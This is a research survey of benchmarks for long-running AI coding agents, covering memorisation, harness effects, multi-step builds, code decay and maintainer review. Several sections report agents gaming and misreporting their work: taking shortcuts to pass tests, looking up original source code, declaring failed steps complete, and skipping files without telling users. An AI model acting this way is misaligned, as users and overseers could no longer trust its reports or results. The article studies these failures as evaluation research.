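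**A larger budget** helps as long as the agent is still making progress. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 solved more tasks with each increase in its reasoning setting except the last, which used many more tokens for no further gain. An Epoch AI post from April, quoted in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), reports that agents on the harder MirrorCode programs were still improving when they reached their token limits. Epoch AI thought Opus 4.6 could plausibly have rebuilt the whole Pkl programming language with more tokens.

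An agent may also use many tokens because it is stuck. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by tokens used. The fifth that used the fewest succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In one harness, none of the 71 runs in which the agent had to summarise its context succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Harder tasks lead to longer runs, which may partly explain this difference.

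**The harness** strongly affects how a model works. GPT-5.5 used a median of 4.8 million tokens per SWE-Marathon run in Codex and 0.4 million in a simpler harness called Terminus 2. The effect on scores varied by model. When Xu and colleagues switched from a harness called OpenHands to Terminus 2, Opus 4.7's score barely changed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 18.3% to 10.4%, and Qwen3.6-Plus's rose from 12.2% to 16.5%. They ran each task only once per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

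Companies often publish scores without describing the harness. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that the scores published in one week of September made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better at coding than GPT-6 and far better than Claude Fable 5.1. When Ding and colleagues at Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 and the slightly older Claude Fable 5 in the same simple harness, Muse Spark solved 45.2% of the E2E-SWE tasks and Fable 5 solved 65.3%.

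**How precisely the task defines its target** may matter most. Ding and colleagues ran the same 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench, with the same harness and all-or-nothing scoring. Eleven of them each completed only about 10% of the tasks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed 61.2% of E2E-SWE. The projects in NL2Repo-Bench are generally smaller, so size does not explain the difference.

NL2Repo-Bench scores the new library with the original project's own tests. Programmers wrote those tests for one particular codebase, so a test may rely on an internal function or an exact error message that another correct version would not have. The document given to the agent is meant to prevent this by describing the functions in detail and, as *Repo0* (2026) notes, the original's architecture. But a correct library can still fail if the document omits a detail that a test needs. Older tests have similar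 faults. Ding and colleagues cite an audit by DeepSWE's designers, who found that SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected a reasonable solution in 24% of the 789 runs they examined.

For E2E-SWE, engineers and a language model wrote new tests that check only what a user of the software could observe, then wrote a specification that covers every behaviour tested. They had agents attempt the tasks, examined each failure and repaired any task that had rejected correct work. In a final audit of 744 attempts, unfair tests had changed the outcome of only 16. That count is approximate because the audit's judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the models under test.

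With specifications this careful, the best model completed two-thirds of the projects without failing a test. But the median specification is about 17,000 characters long, whereas a user might write only "add offline sync to this app". Ding and colleagues say they measure only the stage after someone has worked out what to build. A user who starts with a short request still has to work that out or let the agent guess.

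### Source code the model has seen before

Most of these tests use public open-source projects, so a model may have read the original code in training. Blocking the internet does not prevent it from writing that code from memory.

Ding and colleagues measured this by comparing each agent's code with the original. They took every sequence of 12 consecutive tokens in the new code and counted how many also appear in the original:

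**overlap = sequences that also appear in the original ÷ all sequences in the new code**

Two programmers who solve the same problem separately will produce some identical sequences. For eight of the 13 models, the highest overlap on any task was between 11% and 33%. But Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, and reached about 98% on at least one. Those three models had evidently memorised large parts of some projects.

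This seems to have had little effect on their scores. Opus 5's success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on tasks with high overlap than on the others, a difference of two or three tasks. Fable 5 did slightly worse on the high-overlap tasks. Even if Opus 5's whole advantage came from memory, it would add only about 1.3 points to its total. The overlap measure can miss some uses of memory, though, because a model that remembers how a program works can write the same logic differently. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were also the only two models that scored well above 10% on NL2Repo-Bench, where memory would be especially useful because it could supply details that the document leaves out.

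Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. It has released 22 of the 25 target programs and keeps the other three as a private test set.

Requiring a different programming language makes copying harder, but the results are difficult to interpret. When Yang and colleagues did this, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, while those of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%. The Claude models may have been less able to rely on memorized code, or they may have been weaker in the new languages. The rule led many agents to use Python, which may have suited the GPT models better.

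Test designers can avoid much of the problem by using work that has never been public. DeepSWE uses public projects, but its requests are new, so there were no published solutions to memorise. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) goes further and uses private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, at 38.8%, well below the best scores on E2E-SWE. Memorisation is one possible reason for the gap, but the agents also had to learn each company's own rules, and the test has only ten tasks.

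### Keeping agents from taking shortcuts

An agent with many hours and full control of a computer can look for ways to pass a test without doing the work. It might find the original source code online, submit a thin wrapper around the original program, store the expected answers or interfere with the scoring.

MirrorCode's design makes each of these difficult. The agent has no internet access. Epoch AI scores its code on a separate machine that has no copy of the original program, and the tests are hidden, so a list of stored answers won't pass them. The agent cannot reach the scoring program, which only compares printed text. As a check, Epoch AI told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded against the current version.

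In an experiment on ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the runs by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so Yang and colleagues decided that blocking access was safer than relying on detecting misuse.

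SWE-Marathon allows internet access on 14 of its 20 tasks and has several other defences against shortcuts. Before accepting a task, its designers had an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and they fixed any it found. Other checks run during and after each attempt. In 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, the agent took a step towards a shortcut, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained one. None of these runs received credit. The share of runs with a submitted shortcut ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5.

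Desai and colleagues treat these rates as minimums because their audit could detect a shortcut only if it left evidence in the agent's actions or set off one of the checks. An agent that quietly fitted its code to the visible tests would have done neither.

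## Tests that make an agent keep building on its own code

MirrorCode, SWE-Marathon and E2E-SWE each score an agent on one assignment, but a developer who works with an agent every day asks for one change after another. After offline sync, the developer of the note-taking app may want shared notebooks, then photo attachments, and the agent will build each on code it wrote earlier. If its sync code keeps only the newer version of a note, one person with two devices may never notice. Once five people edit the same notebook, that rule regularly deletes someone's work, and the agent has to redesign the sync code before it can finish the new feature.

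Giving an agent a larger task doesn't test whether it can keep building on its own code. In *SWE-EVO* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out 48 upgrades of Python projects from one release to the next, each touching 21 files on average. GPT-5 completed 21% of them, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. But every upgrade starts from code that people wrote, so an agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions.

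Multi-step SWE makes agents build on their own code, because each request starts from the files the agent left after the previous one. It has 69 tasks with 574 steps, between 5 and 15 per task. Each step is a complete engineering request with its own verifier and a time limit of two to four hours. Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on every task, and a run solves a task only if it passes every step.

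### One interpreter, five versions

In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for Lua, which is a program that runs code written in that small programming language. The agent has to write it in Java without internet access, and then update it from Lua 5.1 to Lua 5.5.

In the first and largest step, the agent gets the Lua 5.1 manual, the official tests, some sample programs and a script for running them, and has to build the whole interpreter. Each later step adds the material for the next version. The fourth instruction is to "make it implement Lua 5.4 instead of the release it implements now".

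Some steps reverse what an earlier step required. For example, Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changed the results of some calculations. An agent that treated all numbers alike in its first version has to change arithmetic throughout the interpreter without breaking behavior that Lua 5.3 kept.

After each step, the verifier rebuilds the interpreter from its source code, runs the official tests for that version and compares the interpreter's output on other programs with the standard interpreter's output. Some of those programs contain errors that should stop them, so an interpreter that runs everything to the end fails. The next step begins from the agent's files even if the verifier rejected them, so a mistake can stay in the code for the rest of the run, though the agent may repair it later.

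In a longer task of the same kind, the agent writes a program that processes transactions on Ethereum, a blockchain, and updates it for 14 successive changes to the network's rules. Of 36 runs, 15 passed the first step. Between 13 and 16 passed each of the next six, and the last three steps had 6, 3 and 6 passes. Three runs passed all 14 steps, taking about seven hours each. At least three others recovered from a failure, since six runs passed the final step and only three passed the one before it. The last steps also add difficult cryptography, so earlier mistakes may not explain the drop in passes.

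### More than half the steps, fewer than a fifth of the tasks

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 56.8% of its steps but solved the whole task in only 18.5% of its runs. It solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. No model ever solved 38 of the 69 tasks. The solve rates differ a lot between the four families of work:

| Family | Tasks | Average steps | What each step asks for | Nine models together | Claude Opus 5.5 |
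|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 18 | 6.3 | Make one part of a library faster without changing its output | 15.0% | 34.7% |
| Migration | 13 | 8.5 | Move an old application to the next release of its framework | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| New features | 18 | 10.8 | Add what a later release of a real project added | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Version upgrade | 20 | 7.8 | Implement the next version of a standard or tool | 2.9% | 8.8% |

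The number of steps explains only part of this. Upgrade tasks have slightly fewer steps than migration tasks, but models solved them about a fifth as often. In an upgrade task, the agent starts from nothing and then has to change behaviour it built itself. A failed optimisation step, by contrast, usually does little harm. In 88% of such failures, the code produced correct output but ran slower than the reference solution, so the next step started from a working library.

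To see how Opus 5.5's two figures fit together, suppose that every step had an independent 56.8% chance of passing. A run of average length, 8.3 steps, would then succeed with this probability:

**0.568^8.3 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%**

Because short tasks are easier to finish than long ones, using each task's actual number of steps raises the estimated solve rate to about 2%. The real rate was about nine times as high, so the passes must be concentrated in certain runs, as with the upgrades in RoadmapBench.

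The results of neighbouring steps confirm this. Across all nine models, 70.2% of steps that followed a pass also passed, compared with 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. Broken code may make the next request harder, but differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same pattern on their own. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of passing any step, and the other half are hard, with a 10% chance. Even if no step affects any other, 82% of steps after a pass will succeed, compared with 18% after a failure, because a failure usually means the task is hard.

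Such differences, both between tasks and between models, clearly play some part. The figures of 70.2% and 14.1% pool models as different as Grok 4.7, which passed 13.9% of its steps, and Opus 5.5, which passed 56.8%. If only the previous step mattered, the nine models together would have solved about 5% of their runs, but they solved 8.7%.

The scoring also adds to the clustering. Most verifiers retest old behaviour, so one fault that the agent never repairs can make every later step fail, even if all the new code is right. To find out whether faulty code also makes new work harder, researchers have to give the agent the same later request starting from correct code. Zeng and colleagues list this comparison as future work.

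### The same request on sound and faulty code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), two Amazon researchers, ran it on a different set of chains in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. The requests are much smaller than the steps in Multi-step SWE. The agent gets each request in a new conversation and never learns whether its work passed the hidden tests.

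They compared how often an agent completed the next request when it started from three kinds of code: the original developers' code, its own code that had passed the tests for every earlier request, and its own code that still failed the tests for some earlier requests. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Developers' code | Own code, all correct | One earlier request failing | Two failing | Three or more failing |
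|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |

When their own code was correct, agents built on it almost as well as on the developers' code, and the largest gap for any model was about four percentage points. They did much worse when their code was faulty. Some of the decline in the table comes from harder requests, since an agent that has already failed several times is probably in a difficult part of the project. To isolate the effect of the faults, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests at the same point in the chain, but starting from the developers' code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on the faulty code, so the faults also contributed to the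 decline.

A further experiment supports this. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and let it attempt one repair. When the repair worked, the next request was no more likely to fail than on code that had always been correct. Restarting the agent on the same files without the message did not help. With the message, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% on average, but the repairs also broke more existing behaviour.

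Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found a smaller effect on new work in chains of only three changes. Agents completed later tasks 5.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own earlier code than from the developers' code. The gap was 14.0 points when the earlier tests also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agent-produced starting points already failed some earlier test, and only 1.9% of attempts from those starting points ended with every test passing. Most of the shortfall in these chains therefore came from old faults that the agents didn't fix.

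The same thing happens in larger projects. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) arranges 98 pieces of work from the histories of seven projects by their dependencies. Models that scored over 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% when they had to continue from their own code, on a scale that combines adding new features with preserving old ones. The agents added working features at a steady rate, but they also kept breaking old behaviour, and eventually faults accumulated faster than the agents fixed them. The best model fully completed only 13.4% of the pieces. These models date from early 2026, and Cuadron and Gupta's chains show large gains since then.

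### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Multiplying per-step success rates failed for Multi-step SWE but works well for Cuadron and Gupta's chains. Agents completed about 95% of requests when they got them one at a time. If each request in a chain had the same independent chance of success, agents would complete all 20 without a failure 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), close to the observed average of 39%. The calculation works because the 95% was measured on sound code, and every request in a chain without failures also starts from sound code. The 56.8% for Multi-step SWE also includes steps that agents attempted on top of earlier failures. The average for completed chains, 51%, is higher than 39% because agents sometimes repaired a fault before the end.

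A steady risk of failure is also what the philosopher Toby Ord proposed for AI agents in general. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that METR's results fit a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If T is the model's 50% time horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is then:

**p = 0.5^(t ÷ T)**

The 50% horizon acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. Ord suggested that this happens because a long task is a series of parts that must all succeed, and agents rarely recover from an earlier mistake.

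Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one more number, k, to the formula:

**p = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)**

When k is 1, this is the old model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon, compared with 25% under the old model, and on 84% of tasks a tenth as long, compared with 93%. METR's own curve fits slightly better still, and the curves predict very different task lengths for a 99% success rate.

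Multi-step SWE's results also suggest that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. In the first fifth of a task, 54.7% of Opus 5.5's runs had passed every step so far. If the same share of the remaining runs had failed in each fifth, about 5% would have been left in the last fifth, but 19.2% were. For every model, the sharpest drop came between the first and second fifths.

The failure rate can appear to fall during a project even if the agent doesn't become more careful as it works. Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to produce this effect, because runs on hard tasks drop out early and the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones. In Multi-step SWE, the first step is also often the biggest. The reference solution for the first version of the PHP interpreter is about 37,000 lines, so a run that gets past that step has already done a large part of the work.

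### Stopping early and reporting success

Agents in Multi-step SWE rarely failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used 24% to 37% of the time allowed and left well over an hour unused. Zeng and colleagues examined 2,157 final messages to find out why the agents had stopped. In the failed steps, they found:

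| Final message | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Reports the step as complete and names no shortcoming | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

The agents that named a problem typically stopped with about 66 minutes left. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the messages without being told which model had written them or whether the step had passed. The labels from a second round matched the first in 94.5% of cases.

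Some models' reports are much more informative than others'. Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps overall, but only 26% of those it reported as complete without reservations. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 86% and 82%, so its claim that a step was complete was almost no evidence that the step had succeeded. Opus 5.5 named a gap in 68% of its failed steps, Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, and no other model in more than 37%.

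An agent can falsely report that it has finished without meaning to deceive. Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and an agent that misunderstands a requirement will write the misunderstanding into its tests. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max had to support a command that moves messages between mail folders. It reversed the order of the command's arguments to pass a test it had written, although a document in its workspace gave the correct order. In another run, Fable 5.1's program for laying out web pages passed every public test but miscalculated the size of certain elements. The public tests included two layouts with such elements, and the hidden tests included 22.

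Agents also saw signs of faults but found reasons to ignore them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program gave an invalid number where the documentation specifies zero. It accepted this because the code from the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

The runs that passed the same steps mostly differed in what they compared their work with. In a task to build software for an encrypted internet connection protocol, a successful Opus 5.5 run set up an independent test program and fixed the bugs it exposed, while a failed Gemini run tried its code against only one other implementation. In a migration task, GPT-6 Astra updated a library without being asked to, which changed how the application handled two web requests. Another run made the same update but compared the result with the original application, saw the difference and undid the update. Zeng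 and colleagues picked out these cases and do not report how often outside comparisons led to a pass.

Cuadron and Gupta also found that an agent's own tests barely reduced its chance of missing a mistake. When they asked models to judge finished code, the models were right only 53% of the time, so a separate evaluator that only reads the code would not have caught much. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), 12 agents reviewed sets of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it did not tell the user. Reviewing files is much simpler than building software, which suggests that difficult work is not the only cause of false reports.

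### Code that works but becomes harder to extend

An agent's code can pass every test and still be a poor base for the next request. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this on 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total, three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new description of what the program should do and extends its own code. It never sees any tests, and the description gives no guidance on how to organise the program.

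In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The tool starts with text searches of Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++. Next it has to match the structure of the code instead of its text, then fix what it finds, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-coded rules for Python in its first version has to rewrite them when the other languages are added.

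SlopCodeBench measures two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a mass:

**mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)**

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and it rises by one with each added condition or loop. Erosion is then:

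**erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions**

A program might have ten small functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines. The small functions have a total mass of 120, as does the large one, so erosion is 0.5. If the agent adds the next feature by inserting more conditions into the large function until it has a complexity of 24 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 288 and erosion rises to 0.71. On a problem with eight checkpoints, Claude Opus 4.7 let its main function grow from 38 lines to 240 in this way. It wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options and never moved that code into a shared function.

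Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68 and verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion also rose in 53% of those projects, but much more slowly. The rates of increase are hard to compare because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while Orlanski and colleagues sampled the GitHub projects' changes at random, regardless of size.

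None of the 15 models in the original experiment completed a problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, and all current tests at 28.1%. The scoring is strict, since one detail missed at the second checkpoint can make a model fail every later one. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of behaviour that the description explicitly states or shows at 66.8% of checkpoints.

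It is less clear that messy code caused these failures. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models an instruction that listed bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for the human projects. But the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. None of the three models passed more checkpoints with the instruction, and in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. If messy code were the main obstacle, making it much tidier should have helped. The result fits Cuadron and Gupta's finding that agents can build on their own code when it is correct. Eight checkpoints may also be too few for a bad structure to become a serious problem.

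Newer models pass few more checkpoints than older ones, and their code is not consistently tidier. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, only three checkpoints more than GPT-5.5. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 0.16 for verbosity, slightly below the human average, but 0.56 for erosion, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.49. Its erosion was 0.70 at the medium setting, so the time a model spends on the work affects the structure of the code.

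### Whether unattended runs only appear to succeed

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, doubts the many reports of agents building complex software alone for hours or days. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) argues that most of these runs failed without their owners noticing. An agent makes a mistake, declares success and builds the next part on top of the mistake, which he calls "silent failing". He says that mutation testing usually exposes the problem. This technique deliberately inserts small faults into a program and checks whether its tests detect them. If they don't, passing them is weak evidence that the program works.

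The experiments above support this account of how runs fail. Agents reported 52% of failed steps as complete without mentioning any gap. Mistakes they missed raised the chance that later requests would fail, and they seldom went back to fix them. Someone who reads only the closing messages of such a run could easily believe it had succeeded.

Carlini's compiler can build Linux and Cursor's browser displays web pages, so Gorman goes too far in describing them as projects that "didn't work". Both had serious faults, many of which their developers published. Agents don't always fail silently either, since Opus 5.5 named a gap in about two-thirds of its failed steps.

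Gorman also sees growing reason to think that nobody will ever achieve reliable long runs with this kind of technology. The trend in Cuadron and Gupta's results points the other way. All three of these models worked alone, in the same simple harness:

| Model | Released | Chains correct at the end | Chains without any failure on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 39.2% | 27.5% |
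| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 66.7% | 55.8% |

A third of Opus 5.5's chains still ended with broken software, and on Multi-step SWE, where the steps are much larger, more than four in five of its runs failed at least one step. Gorman is right that long unattended runs are not yet reliable. The rapid gains within a few months cast doubt on the claim that they never will be, but three models from one company are not enough to predict how far the gains will go.

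## Whether code that passes its tests is good enough to keep

The people responsible for a project may not want an agent's code even when it passes every test. In an open-source project, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project. Tests check how the program behaves, but a maintainer also wants the change to follow the project's conventions, leave unrelated code alone, come with its own tests and documentation, and be easy to modify later. Researchers call a change mergeable if a maintainer would accept it as it stands.

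### A correct function that needed more work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) contains a small example from stdlib, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code. The task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting any visible character. This is tricky because a computer may store a single emoji as several codes, such as seven for a family of four. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote a version that behaved correctly on the project's 26 tests, which included Hindi text and emoji with different skin tones.

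METR still judged that the project could not merge the patch. The agent wrote its own routine for counting visible characters, although the library already had a function for this, which the human programmer used. The agent also added three checks on the type of input, which METR considered redundant, and a branch to handle a count of zero, which can never run because the line above makes the count at least one. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation and broke the project's formatting rules.

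None of this affects anyone who uses the function today, but it makes later work harder. If someone speeds up the library's counting function, the agent's routine won't get faster. If someone edits the new function, there are too few tests to show whether they broke it. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the patch. Later work gets even harder if nobody fixes it and the agent keeps adding such code, as happened in SlopCodeBench.

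### None of 15 patches ready to merge

The function was one of 18 tasks that METR took from stdlib and Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. METR first ran the developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, and 38% of the agent's runs passed. Its staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and considered none of them mergeable. The table shows how many patches had each kind of fault.

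| Fault | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 2 | 7 |

Every patch had at least three of these faults. Except in the first row, patches that passed the tests had about as many faults as those that failed, so the test results were a poor guide to the rest of the work. METR had even told the agent to run any formatting checks the project provided.

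METR advises against relying too heavily on the exact numbers because the sample is so small. Its own staff also did the judging. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and need strict rules, whereas the developer of the note-taking app could probably do without half of that documentation.

### Maintainers review the patches themselves

In a larger comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers of well-known Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judge 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-benchVerified. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe models that are now well out of date.

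The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had in fact merged, without being told which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

**adjusted rate = share of the model's patches accepted ÷ 0.68**

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Before this adjustment, maintainers would have merged only a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Even after it, the rejection rate was about half. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these issues, measured in human working time, was about 50 minutes based on test results and about eight minutes based on maintainers' decisions, although METR warns that such estimates are unstable when tasks are this similar in length.

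Some patches failed review because of their style, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem. The gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance ranged from 18 percentage points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that difference may reflect the reviewer's standards as much as the project.

METR made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, but it was also harsher than normal review because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks.

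Maintainers also turned down almost a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had already accepted, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad. A large gap remains even after the adjustment, which accounts for these rejections.

The comparison favours the human programmers in a different way, because their patches were finished versions, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. OpenAI points out that merged code often follows long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The study shows that a test score overstates how much of an agent's work is ready to use. It doesn't show that people write better first drafts than these models did, since a human's first draft might well have done worse than 68%.

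### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a score

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, had maintainers write down what they would check in a patch, so that software could apply the same criteria to any patch. Hiring maintainers to read every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. More than 20 open-source developers took part and spent over 40 hours on each task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the first version in June. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, keeps the method but uses more projects and larger changes.

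The agent gets a short request and the project's written guidelines, and has to work out the rest from the code. Ordinary tests check whether the patch works and whether old features still work. The grading program also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the change cannot show that the change worked. Another check limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model judges readability and style, following the maintainer's instructions.

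Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse the patch for failing any one of them. The others have weights but would not prevent a merge. The score is:

**score = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight, or 0 if the patch fails any blocker**

If the criteria for offline sync have a total weight of 10, a patch that fails only a naming convention with a weight of 1 scores 90%. A patch that fails only a blocker with a weight of 3, such as a requirement to leave the login code alone, scores 0 instead of 70%.

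One task shows how fine these judgements can be. The agent had to add a helper called LOG_WARNING to a C++ program and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the error stream, std::cerr. With a made-up message, the two styles look like this:

```cpp
// What the maintainer required
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes old notes.\n"
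              << "Make a copy first.\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 tended to write
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes old notes.\n";
std::cerr << "Make a copy first.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, but if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the second will put half the warning in the file and half on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scored zero.

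Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports two results from November that are newer than Cognition's table. Here they are with some of Cognition's own:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | not reported |
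| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of its patches met every blocker, because a patch that fails a blocker scores zero and no patch can score more than 100%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since most acceptable patches will miss a minor criterion or two, so the score is not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge.

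The newer version separates the models much more clearly. Its criteria place more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Its tasks are also larger, and the average reference solution changes 89% more lines, so thoroughness may not be the main reason the weaker models fell so far.

Paying for more computation does not reliably raise scores. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task at its highest effort setting and scored lower than at the next setting down. A setting that cost $6.72 did about as well as Opus 5.5 at its maximum. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

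Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used FrontierCode 1.1 to advertise its own model as nearly equal to Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. SWE-2 came sixth of eight models in Cognition's table for version 2.0, so the new test does not obviously favour it. But Lu and colleagues said in June that they had no plans to release the tasks, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so it is not an independent measurement.

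Written criteria are also more rigid than human reviewers, whose judgments vary. METR's maintainers often disagreed with decisions their own projects had made, and another C++ developer might have accepted the LOG_WARNING patch with a comment.

### Rules that only the company knows

An open-source project usually explains its conventions in public, but a company's rules may exist only in its code and business tools. An agent that misses one of these rules can charge customers the wrong amount. Real-SWE, the September 2026 test that Specific Labs built from private company code, includes many such rules.

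In one task, a service is sending invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a quote from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the rejection but still issue the invoice. The request gives these rules in one dense paragraph, and the agent has to work out from the code where each one applies.

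Specific Labs ran each of eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each of ten tasks, for 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, succeeding in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra in Codex succeeded in 27, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 13.

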